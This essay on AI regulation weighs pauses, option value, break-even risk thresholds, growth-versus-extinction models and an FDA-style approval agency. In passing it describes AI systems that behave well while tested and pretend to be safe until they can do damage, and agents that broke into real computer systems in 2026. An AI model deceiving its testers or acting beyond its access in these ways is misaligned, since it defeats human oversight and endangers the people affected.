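Courts already use a threshold of this kind. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that the law imposes strict liability, which applies even to people who took reasonable precautions, for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting or keeping a tiger. These activities are uncommon and can seriously endanger others even when people are careful. Frontier AI would fit this description if exceptionalists are right about the danger. But the dangers of dynamite are well established, whereas the evidence that AI could cause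 extinction is mostly theoretical. The threshold therefore has to consider the quality of the evidence as well as the size of the risk. Otherwise, people could claim an externality for anything they disliked. One reader gave the example of banning gay sex because God might punish the whole city with a hurricane.

### A charge or a ban

Strictly, the argument supports making developers pay for the risk rather than banning them, but in the illustration both have the same effect. A 1 per cent chance of losing a life valued at $1 million is worth $10,000, and a developer with $1 trillion could offer each of 8 billion people only $125, so it would have to stop. If it reduced the risk to one in 8,000, $125 would be enough and it could go ahead. The argument therefore supports a ban that ends once developers can show that the risk is small enough to pay for. It also suggests that safety rules alone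 are not enough because, as Shavell notes, a firm that follows them still pays nothing for the remaining risk.

Requiring consent is stricter than requiring payment, because some people would refuse a substantial risk of death at any price. If everyone must agree, a single refusal would block development permanently. Exceptionalists can avoid this by letting an authority set a fair price for everyone, but then people have not consented to the risk, and consent was the main reason for treating AI differently from drugs.

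The rule also applies to the people enforcing a ban. Yudkowsky would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs, a risk that billions of people have not agreed to either. He can reply that this risk is smaller than the one the ban would prevent. That may be true, but it is an argument about total deaths that a consequentialist could make without mentioning rights.

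## Irreversible harm and learning from failure

Another exceptionalist argument, which doesn't depend on rights or consent, starts from the usual case for permissive policy, that people learn more by trying things than by predicting how they will go. Companies sell a new product, users discover its faults, and someone fixes it or takes it off the market. Nobody has to foresee every fault, and officials don't block good products over faults they wrongly predicted. Leaded petrol, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer and thalidomide all did serious harm, but societies found out, stopped those uses and mostly recovered.

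A policy of trial and error depends on people noticing a failure, tracing its cause and still being able to do something about it. Governments took decades to act on leaded petrol, but trial and error eventually worked because enough people were alive and healthy to correct the mistake.

In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, Scott Aaronson applied the permissive approach to AI. He noted that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He suggested letting curiosity outweigh fear until the concrete harm reached perhaps 0.001 per cent of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. This rule is sensible if small harms come before large ones. Aaronson also set a limit on existential risk, saying he might accept up to a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in return for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions.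 One reader replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 30 per cent, in which case Aaronson would have to oppose the technology under his own limit.

### Never staking everything

In his reply to Aaronson, Alexander bases his warning against betting everything on the Kelly rule, a formula for how much a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that she can repeat. If a win doubles the stake and a loss forfeits it, she should bet a fraction 2p − 1 of her money each time, where p is her chance of winning. At a 75 per cent chance, she should bet half.

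Suppose she starts with $1,000 and wins 15 of 20 bets, the average number. If she bets half her money each time, she finishes with about $13,700. If she bets 90 per cent each time, she finishes with $152. If she bets everything, her first loss leaves her with nothing. Betting everything still has the highest average result, about $3.3 million, but that average comes from a 0.3 per cent chance of winning all 20 bets and finishing with about $1 billion.

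Alexander thinks technology as a whole is an excellent bet, so societies should take it often. Ten gambles like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, would probably leave some people dead in accidents and everyone else rich. If each failure instead killed everyone, humanity would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten.

Alexander's readers pointed out that the Kelly rule suits only some gamblers. It maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which makes sense for someone who cares equally about every doubling of her money. Someone who values every dollar equally should bet everything every time. The rule therefore assumes an aversion to ruin and can't be used to prove that ruin is special. Taken literally, it also rejects any chance of losing everything, however small, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Alexander doesn't go that far, since he grants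 that even the first vaccination carried a minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone. He needs a threshold for acceptable risk, which the Kelly rule doesn't supply.

Another reader used the same rule to argue against him. AI research consists of many projects, and a Kelly gambler would start with a small bet and bet more if it paid off. Chess programs, image generators and chatbots were all bets of this kind, and people survived them. This is the best of the objections and it describes the past well, but it applies to the future only if the next bet can also be small. Exceptionalists fear that at some level of ability an AI system could take control and keep it, and a developer who reached that level through a small improvement would lose as much as one who reached it through a large one.

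### What waiting is worth

Economists explain more exactly why permanence matters. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the irreversibility effect in 1974, as did Claude Henry independently. If nobody can undo a choice and better information is coming, a decision-maker has an extra reason to prefer the alternative she can change later, even if she doesn't mind risk. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

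Suppose that a technology has a 0.9 probability of being safe, and that building it brings a gain of 1 if it is. Waiting reveals whether it is safe, but brings a loss of 0.1 either way. Someone who waits will build only if the technology is safe, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8, however bad a failure would have been. If a failure brings a loss of 0.5, the expected value of building immediately is 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85, so trial and error is better. If a failure is just as likely but brings a loss of 100, the expected value of building immediately is 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, so waiting is far better.

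All of this assumes that the builder learns something by waiting. The table shows what happens if the builder waits and learns nothing, and it adds a middle case in which a failure causes a loss of 5.

| Cost of failure | Build now | Wait, learn, then decide | Wait, learn nothing, then build | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 100 | −9.1 | 0.8 | −9.2 | 0 |

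If the builder learns nothing by waiting, a pause is never the best choice. She should build immediately if a failure would mean a loss of 5, and never build if it would mean a loss of 100. An exceptionalist who wants a temporary halt therefore has to explain what people would learn during it or how they would use it to make the technology safer. Otherwise the argument supports either no halt or a permanent one.

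Real tests fall in between. Suppose that waiting exposes only half of unsafe technologies, and that the builder goes ahead whenever she finds nothing wrong. If a failure has a value of −100, the expected value of this plan is 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.1 = −4.2. Waiting would have to expose more than 92 per cent of unsafe technologies for the plan to be better than never building. That is a demanding standard for AI, since a system with its own aims might behave well because it was being tested.

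Restrictions can also cause irreversible harm. Patients could die waiting for a cure that AI would have found, and some critics fear that governments would never give up the political control that a halt requires. A full calculation would include these harms in the loss from waiting, which the example sets at only 0.1.

Lessons are also of little use if nobody can act on them. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments need years to build the ability to regulate AI well, so they should start before they know whether they will need it. They propose reporting rules for developers, protection for whistleblowers, government capacity to test models and better security for the models. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and companies could carry on much as before. Because the plan keeps the option to intervene open at low cost, someone who thinks AI is probably beneficial,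 as Winter and Bullock do, can support it. It will not satisfy anyone who expects no clear evidence of danger before a catastrophe.

### A model of slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) works out what option value implies for a whole economy. In its model, many sectors can each keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which would damage every sector using it in proportion to how capable the technology had become, and some of those sectors could not switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but it becomes less likely with each year that passes without one.

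In the simplest version of the model, a sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector will be stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector loses. It depends on the damage δ (as a multiple of the new technology's output), the discount rate ρ, and the growth rates g_O and g_N.

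In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It locks half of the sectors using the new technology into it and does damage worth between one and five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8 per cent. A sector facing damage of twice its output would then gain about 0.13 of its old yearly output by switching, but its expected loss would be about 0.28, so it should keep waiting. The whole economy takes about 40 years to switch.

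If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, the switch should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman's explanation for this surprising result is that faster progress makes a disaster worse, while a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits that come later. The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3.8 per cent growth, the discounted total of continuing damage is 500 times the first year's damage, against about 71 times at 2.6 per cent. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster progress generally means that sectors should adopt it sooner.

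Companies in the model switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. A simpler rule would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

The model supports gradual adoption, but it gives much weaker support to a ban on training frontier AI. It treats damage as lost output and assumes that society survives the disaster, with half of the affected sectors returning to the old technology. It also assumes that confidence in the technology's safety grows as time passes without a disaster, regardless of how widely the technology is used. But twenty years without a disaster from weak AI systems might reveal very little about the safety of strong ones.

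Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, drop this last assumption. In their model, people learn about a technology partly by waiting and partly by expanding its use, and the expansion can't be reversed. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how a company learns or how far its interests differ from society's. The limit would be zero only while the evidence was bad enough. But the model assumes that harm rises smoothly from nothing as the technology grows, so a small enough step can do only a little damage. Anyone who expects a sudden loss of control would reject that assumption.

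Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, suggest a way to learn about a product's faults with less exposure to them. The regulator would decide whether a product could go on sale immediately or had to go through a confined trial, and would use the results to approve or withdraw it. This would work well for a product whose faults appear during the trial and don't spread beyond it.

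### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI failures will be too sudden or too large to correct. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly enough for people to adapt. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

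Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to catch dangerous systems early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it broke traffic laws or stole them, its owner would switch it off and nobody would trust that design with anything important. Markets and regulators reinforce this. Cruise, a self-driving car company that took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is.

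Their policy is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep working. Governments would strengthen computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and set up early warning systems. These measures help whether an attack comes from a criminal, a state or an AI system. Nonproliferation, by contrast, fails as soon as one model leaks or training becomes cheap, and it leaves a few companies with most of the power.

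In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would change the economy slowly but thought its dangers might justify stopping companies from releasing some products. They replied that publicly available models trail the best ones by only a few months, so restrictions provide little extra time. Security researchers have had free software that finds flaws far faster than any human for years, and defenders gained the most from it. But they conceded that attackers don't face the slow organisational change that delays everyone else, and that the American government has been poor at building resilience.

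That concession also matters for misalignment. If an AI system became dangerous inside a laboratory, it would not matter how long hospitals and factories took to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor see most of the risk in deployment, so slow adoption reassures them more than it should reassure someone who worries about risks during development.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with them mainly about speed. Its members argue in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will invalidate any list of things AI can't do. If they are right, slow adoption in the past is weak evidence about what comes next. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a narrower objection, that AI could be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. This is logically correct, but it doesn't show that a sudden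 change is coming.

The robot example also leaves out the case that worries exceptionalists most, because the robot fails openly. Alexander fears a system that pretends to work well until it can do the most damage. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers can look for it by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems. They may be right, but a method that catches most deceptive systems is enough only if people can survive the ones it misses. Resilience is a good answer to cyberattacks, but it has the same limit because people cannot recover from extinction.

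Narayanan and Kapoor favour wider access to powerful models, including models that anyone can download, but accept that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They want governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, an approach that depends on there being time to do so.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into real computer systems, and developers paused some of their work afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that misbehaviour would bring "immediate shutdown and redesign", and the pauses look much like that. The damage was also small enough for people to respond, as trial and error requires.

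Exceptionalists can point out that these agents reached real systems before anyone stopped them, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected a system to prove reliable on minor tasks before it got access to anything important. The developers could pause afterwards because the agents had neither the ability nor the aim to prevent it, but a more capable system might have had both.

The break-ins weaken the claim that AI will give no warning before a catastrophe, but only somewhat, because a system that hid its behaviour well would not appear among the detected incidents. The pauses are harder to judge. They were worthwhile if developers learned enough to recognise the next dangerous system before it acted. Similar break-ins after a pause would suggest that developers had not learned enough.

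## How large the risk must be

A pause in AI development may lead to deaths even if nothing goes wrong during it. If advanced AI would cure most diseases, many people who died during the pause would otherwise have lived. Supporters of a pause therefore have to argue that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh those deaths.

### The break-even point

In the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Matthew Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed how large the risk must be to justify strict AI regulation. Barnett thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was not much higher than 10 per cent. He argued that at that level of risk, rules that delayed AI for long would probably cause the early deaths of many people now alive, including his family and friends. Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would accept a pause of one year instead of ten. He guessed that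 a one-year pause, just as developers reached human-level AI, would provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause and improve the chance of a good outcome by at least 10 percentage points.

Barnett replied that no policy could easily cut a risk of little more than 10 per cent by 10 percentage points. He also proposed a much lower threshold. Before the Covid pandemic, about 0.7 per cent of people died each year, so a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo accepted that figure for anyone who cares mostly about people alive today. Barnett thought a pause could plausibly achieve this, though he doubted the explanations he had heard of how a pause would make AI safer.

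The same reasoning applies to longer delays. A delay of T years benefits people now alive if

reduction in risk > 0.7 × T + c,

where c is any risk that the policy itself creates, and everything is in percentage points. If c is zero, the bar is 0.7 points for one year and 7 points for ten. If the policy adds 1 point of risk, the bars rise to 1.7 and 8. Someone who puts the risk at 80 per cent needs a harmless ten-year pause to remove less than a tenth of it. At 10 per cent, the pause would have to remove 70 per cent of the risk, and at 5 per cent no ten-year pause could pass.

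Each extra year of the pause must also cut the risk enough to be worthwhile. Suppose that ten years would cut the risk by 8 points and that, as Kokotajlo guessed, the first year provides half of that. The first year's 4 points far exceed the 0.7 needed to justify it. The other nine years together cut the risk by only 4 points, less than the 6.3 needed to justify them, so the pause should end well before the tenth year.

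The calculation makes several large assumptions: AI that went well would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, AI that went badly would kill everyone, a pause would delay AI by its full length with no rush to catch up afterwards, every death counts equally, and nothing else about life improves. The first matters a great deal. If AI gave people who would have died during the pause only twenty more years each, while a catastrophe took sixty years from everyone, the bar for a one-year pause would fall to about 0.2 points.

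The formula is also too strict when the risk is high. If AI is likely to kill everyone, most of the people who die during a pause would have died anyway. After allowing for this, a one-year pause needs to cut a 10 per cent risk by about 0.6 percentage points, but an 80 per cent risk by less than 0.2 points.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom develops the same trade-off in more detail, comparing humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, but they would have about 1,400 if AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so any risk below 97 per cent would be worth taking. That figure is startlingly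 high partly because the calculation assumes that the only alternative is never to launch. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33 per cent.

When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually a few years at most, or longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. In many of his cases, developers should reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. This fits Kokotajlo's guess but isn't independent evidence for it, because Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. He also assumes that the system does no harm while they study it, which many exceptionalists would dispute.

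### People not yet born

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom's calculations leave out future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse this stance all things considered, but thought it worth working out as one part of a fuller view.

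Counting future generations greatly lowers the bar, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, whereas a short delay leads mainly to deaths among people alive now. If a hundred people would live in the future for each person alive today, and their lives count equally, the bar for a one-year pause falls from 0.7 points to about 0.007, and the bar for a ten-year pause is about 0.07. Almost any pause that made AI safer would meet these bars.

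The risk the policy creates doesn't shrink in the same way. If a pause led to a permanent dictatorship, future generations would suffer too, so c counts in full. For someone who gives the distant future great weight, the question is therefore whether a pause removes more permanent risk than it adds, and the number of years hardly matters.

Barnett would not give the future that much weight. He thinks morality may allow people to favor those close to them, and he has no strong urge to sacrifice everyone he loves for a slightly better chance that the species survives. He also thinks AI systems that replaced people would probably have moral value of their own, which would make human extinction a smaller loss.

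### Risks that the policy creates

Drake Thomas devised the earlier example, in which a ten-year delay makes AI easier to control but lowers the chance of a good outcome from 10 per cent to 5. The delay cuts the risk of extinction by 10 points, which exceeds the 7-point threshold, but raises the risk from dictatorship by 15.

Richard Ngo, another participant in the discussion of Tabarrok's post, thinks this possibility should divide people who worry about AI. He wrote that those who put the risk at 10 per cent used to be "natural allies" of those who put it above 80 per cent. But he thinks the rules that the second group considers sufficient might themselves cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. Suppose a policy halves the risk from AI but creates 10 percentage points of new risk. It would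 reduce a risk of 80 per cent to 50, but raise a risk of 10 per cent to 15. Two people who agreed about the policy's effects could therefore be right, on their own estimates of the risk, to vote differently on it.

Ngo quoted the researcher Scott Garrabrant's principle that if you think everything is doomed, "you should try not to mess anything up." If pessimists are right, humanity probably loses whatever anyone does. Much of the hope therefore lies in their being wrong, and in that case it would be bad for them to take big gambles on everyone's behalf.

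For example, a pessimist might be 90 per cent sure that humanity has no chance of survival without drastic action, and think that the chance is 90 per cent if he is wrong. The overall chance of survival without drastic action is then 9 per cent. Suppose drastic action would give humanity a 5 per cent chance if he is right, but cut the chance to 30 per cent if he is wrong. The overall chance falls to 7.5 per cent, so he should not act. If the action would instead give humanity a 10 per cent chance if he is right, the overall chance rises to 12 per cent and he should act. Garrabrant's principle is a useful warning, but the decision depends on the probabilities. Kokotajlo made a similar point when he said that surgery often goes badly too, yet it makes sense for a patient who will probably die without it.

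The two groups can still agree on mild measures. Kokotajlo's minimum was to make developers tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they expect those systems to behave well. This would cause little delay and probably little risk, so it wouldn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. His maximum was a single United Nations project for all research on human-level AI, which is much more likely to divide the two groups.

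### Growth against extinction

Longer lives are only one of the benefits that AI might bring. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for getting richer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, first considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Using it is worthwhile as long as

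δ × v ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today.

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the left side is 12 per cent and the society should stop immediately. At 1 per cent, the left side is 6 per cent, so the society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption is equally good, the society should use the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer, and the total chance of extinction would reach one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as economists often assume, the society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk would be 4 per cent.

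In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 2 or 3, wealth can improve life only up to a limit.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
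| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

Jones also finds that caring more about the future can make society accept more risk. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and a halved death rate, a lower discount rate raises the cutoff from about 30 per cent to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too. In the calculation above, future generations made a pause much easier to justify. Jones gets a different result because his society must adopt AI now or never. If it can wait and adopt a safer version later, future people still get nearly all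 the benefit. Jones says that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses to the model, along with growth from sources other than AI, and these additions weaken the case for accepting high risks. In 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that calculated the best pauses. The corrected results include a pause in some cases where the original results had none.

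Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people consider extinction worse. Their view implies lower cutoffs than his.

Society can also reduce the risk without delaying AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that Americans would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death. In most of the cases he models, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year to reduce AI risk, even when he gives no weight to future generations. That result supports a large research budget more directly than it supports a halt.

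### What experts estimate

The most recent detailed estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end of it. The median expert put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 1, 5 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Extinction is much worse than such a catastrophe, so its probability must be lower.

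Other surveys cover different events. A study reported by the University of Queensland (2026) found that experts considered 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results if nobody acted over the next five years. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy, so those figures are little help in estimating the risk of extinction.

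A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives median answers of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of the question. All these figures are opinions about something that has never happened, and the medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed.

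If the risk is 10 per cent, a one-year pause would have to remove about 7 per cent of that risk to benefit people now alive. If the risk is 1 per cent, the pause would have to remove 70 per cent of it, which seems unachievable. But the lower estimates assume slow progress, in which AI remains an assistant to human workers. Such an AI probably wouldn't end death by disease either, so people would lose less if it were delayed. Taking the benefits from an optimistic forecast and the risk from a cautious one makes any pause look worse than it is.

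### Pascal's mugging

Some critics think that exceptionalists argue from a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Philosophers call the problem with such arguments Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises a philosopher a fantastic reward for handing over his wallet. If the philosopher doubts him, the mugger promises more, until even a minute chance that he is telling the truth seems to make the deal worthwhile. Anyone who reasons this way will give up everything they have to whoever claims the highest stakes.

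In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, the economist James Broughel says that advocates of AI regulation use existential risk to shut down debate about policy, because almost any cost seems worth bearing for a small chance of saving humanity. He would require them to show empirically that the problem exists and to prove that their solution would work. He also recommends comparing the risks a rule reduces with those it creates, much as the break-even formula does.

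Broughel concedes that strict oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He accepts legal limits on software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. Exceptionalists reply that 5 or 10 per cent isn't a tiny probability, and that people take precautions against much smaller ones. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that a few people's willingness to act on a chance of one in a sextillion is no reason to dismiss all work on existential risk. If those estimates of 5 or 10 per cent are even roughly right, Broughel and the exceptionalists disagree more about the evidence than about the principle.

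The exceptionalists' reply is incomplete because, as Thornley (2026) points out in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, what matters is the chance that a particular action prevents the disaster. One protester may have almost no chance of preventing even a likely catastrophe. A treaty between the United States and China could change the risk far more, but its supporters still have to show that it would.

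The break-even formula already requires this, because it weighs the harm of a delay against the reduction in risk. Someone who counts only people now alive will reject a one-year pause that reduces the risk by one in a million. If the calculation includes trillions of future people, even that pause might pass, and Pascal's mugging becomes a danger. Shulman and Thornley warn that this kind of argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which democratic governments cannot impose. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

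Broughel's demand for proof also has a weakness, because nobody could regulate after an extinction. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, imagines government scientists who report a substantial risk of enormous harm from a new technology but cannot quantify it. He argues that officials should not ignore such a warning just because it lacks a number. That is reasonable for precautions that impose little burden. But a ten-year halt has to clear a bar of 7 points for people now alive, and its supporters need at least a rough estimate to claim that it would.

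## An approval agency for AI modelled on drug regulation

An approval agency would let a developer release a frontier model once the developer had convinced officials that it was safe enough. The delay would depend on the evidence, unlike a pause lasting a fixed number of years. The proposal is awkward for exceptionalists because they are critical of the FDA, the kind of agency it would copy.

### How approval would work

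In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a regulator requiring a company to test its product, then using the results to decide whether the company may proceed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was weaker because it made some developers report test results to the government but gave officials no power to block a release based on them.

Linking the two powers changes how companies behave. Regulators usually want stronger evidence than companies would, so companies test more. They also try to keep the regulator's trust, because much of their future profit depends on products that still need approval. AI developers replace their best models within months, so they might value that trust even more.

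For frontier AI, the law would first define which models need approval, probably by the computing power used to train them or by their scores on tests of dangerous abilities. The company that trained a model would apply. Companies that build products on someone else's model might have to apply too, because they can add or remove safeguards, but they often know too little about the model to test it well.

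A drug company needs permission before it tests a new drug on people and again before it sells the drug. An AI agency could also require approval at several stages. Before a large training run, the developer would describe the planned model, how it would protect the model from theft, and what results would make it stop. Before its own staff began using the finished model in their work, the developer would report early test results. Before release, it would submit a full file containing measurements of dangerous abilities, studies of the model's internals, a plan for monitoring customers, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

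Javorsky argues in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that AI developers should carry the burden of proof, as drug companies do. An agency would then need experts to judge that proof. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, and that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, but there is no comparable workforce for AI.

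After approving a drug, the FDA can order more studies, change the label or remove the drug from sale. An AI agency could demand new safeguards, limit who may use a model or order the developer to switch it off. These powers would work for a model that runs on the developer's computers, but once people have downloaded a model, no agency can get every copy back.

### How the proposal developed

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed an early version of such an agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He thought criminal law and accident law would cope badly with complex learning algorithms. The agency would approve the most dangerous algorithms only if their makers showed that they were safe and effective for their intended use.

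The idea reached Congress on 16 May 2023, when a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies. Marcus asked for an FDA-like regime for models deployed on a large scale. Altman preferred the comparison with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards and ways for regulators to monitor developers and enforce compliance, possibly including licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then released a plan for a licensing agency, but Congress didn't enact it.

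In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, published a report on what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. One of the agency's main achievements, in AI Now's view, was to make drug companies investigate and document how their products work. Companies once revealed little about their drugs, but the FDA now publishes much of what they submit. AI Now thinks producing this kind of information matters even more for AI, because developers understand their own systems poorly and have reasons to keep what they know private.

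One rationalist reader was baffled that the report never asked whether the FDA does more harm than good. That is a serious omission, but the point about information still holds, because the best defence of drug approval is also that trials produce knowledge. A critic could reply that governments can demand test results without having a veto. Carpenter and Ezell answer that the FDA's ability to write new testing rules depends heavily on its power to refuse approval.

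### Where the model fits poorly

Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who traced the FDA's reputation, circulated a draft of his argument in January 2024. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) and his later paper with Ezell both examine what approval needs to work. Officials have to identify the product and its maker, know which harms to look for, see that the tests took place and catch companies that skip the process. Drugs meet these conditions fairly well, though neither paper takes a position on whether approval is good policy for drugs.

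The product is harder to define for AI. The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, whereas one frontier model drafts letters, finds flaws in software and answers questions about chemistry. Doctors may prescribe a drug for a use that the FDA hasn't approved, but almost every use of a general-purpose model would be unapproved. An agency could avoid this problem by testing only for a few abilities that might lead to catastrophe. Exceptionalists would probably welcome that, since ordinary uses worry them much less.

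Those tests would still lack an agreed endpoint, the result that counts as success or failure. Researchers know that drugs often damage the liver, how to measure the damage and how often it kills. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the harms from frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen. The stress tests regulators ran on banks before 2008 didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

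The FDA often approves drugs on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, which stands in for survival. A surrogate can mislead badly. Some heart rhythm drugs used in the 1980s suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths among patients who had had heart attacks. Tests of AI models are surrogates too, and nobody has checked them against the outcome they are supposed to predict, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

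A randomised trial exposed that mistake, but AI has no full equivalent of such a trial. Researchers can measure how much a model helps with a dangerous task by giving some volunteers the model and others only a search engine. They can't randomly assign societies to live with or without superintelligence.

Large samples help less in testing AI than in testing drugs. If a model does nothing dangerous in a million test tasks, and customers' tasks resemble those, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of dangerous behaviour is below three in a million. For a model that handles a billion tasks, that could still mean nearly 3,000 dangerous acts. Drug trials miss rare harms for the same reason, but each harm usually affects one patient. A model may also behave well because it is being tested, whereas a drug affects the liver the same way inside and outside a trial.

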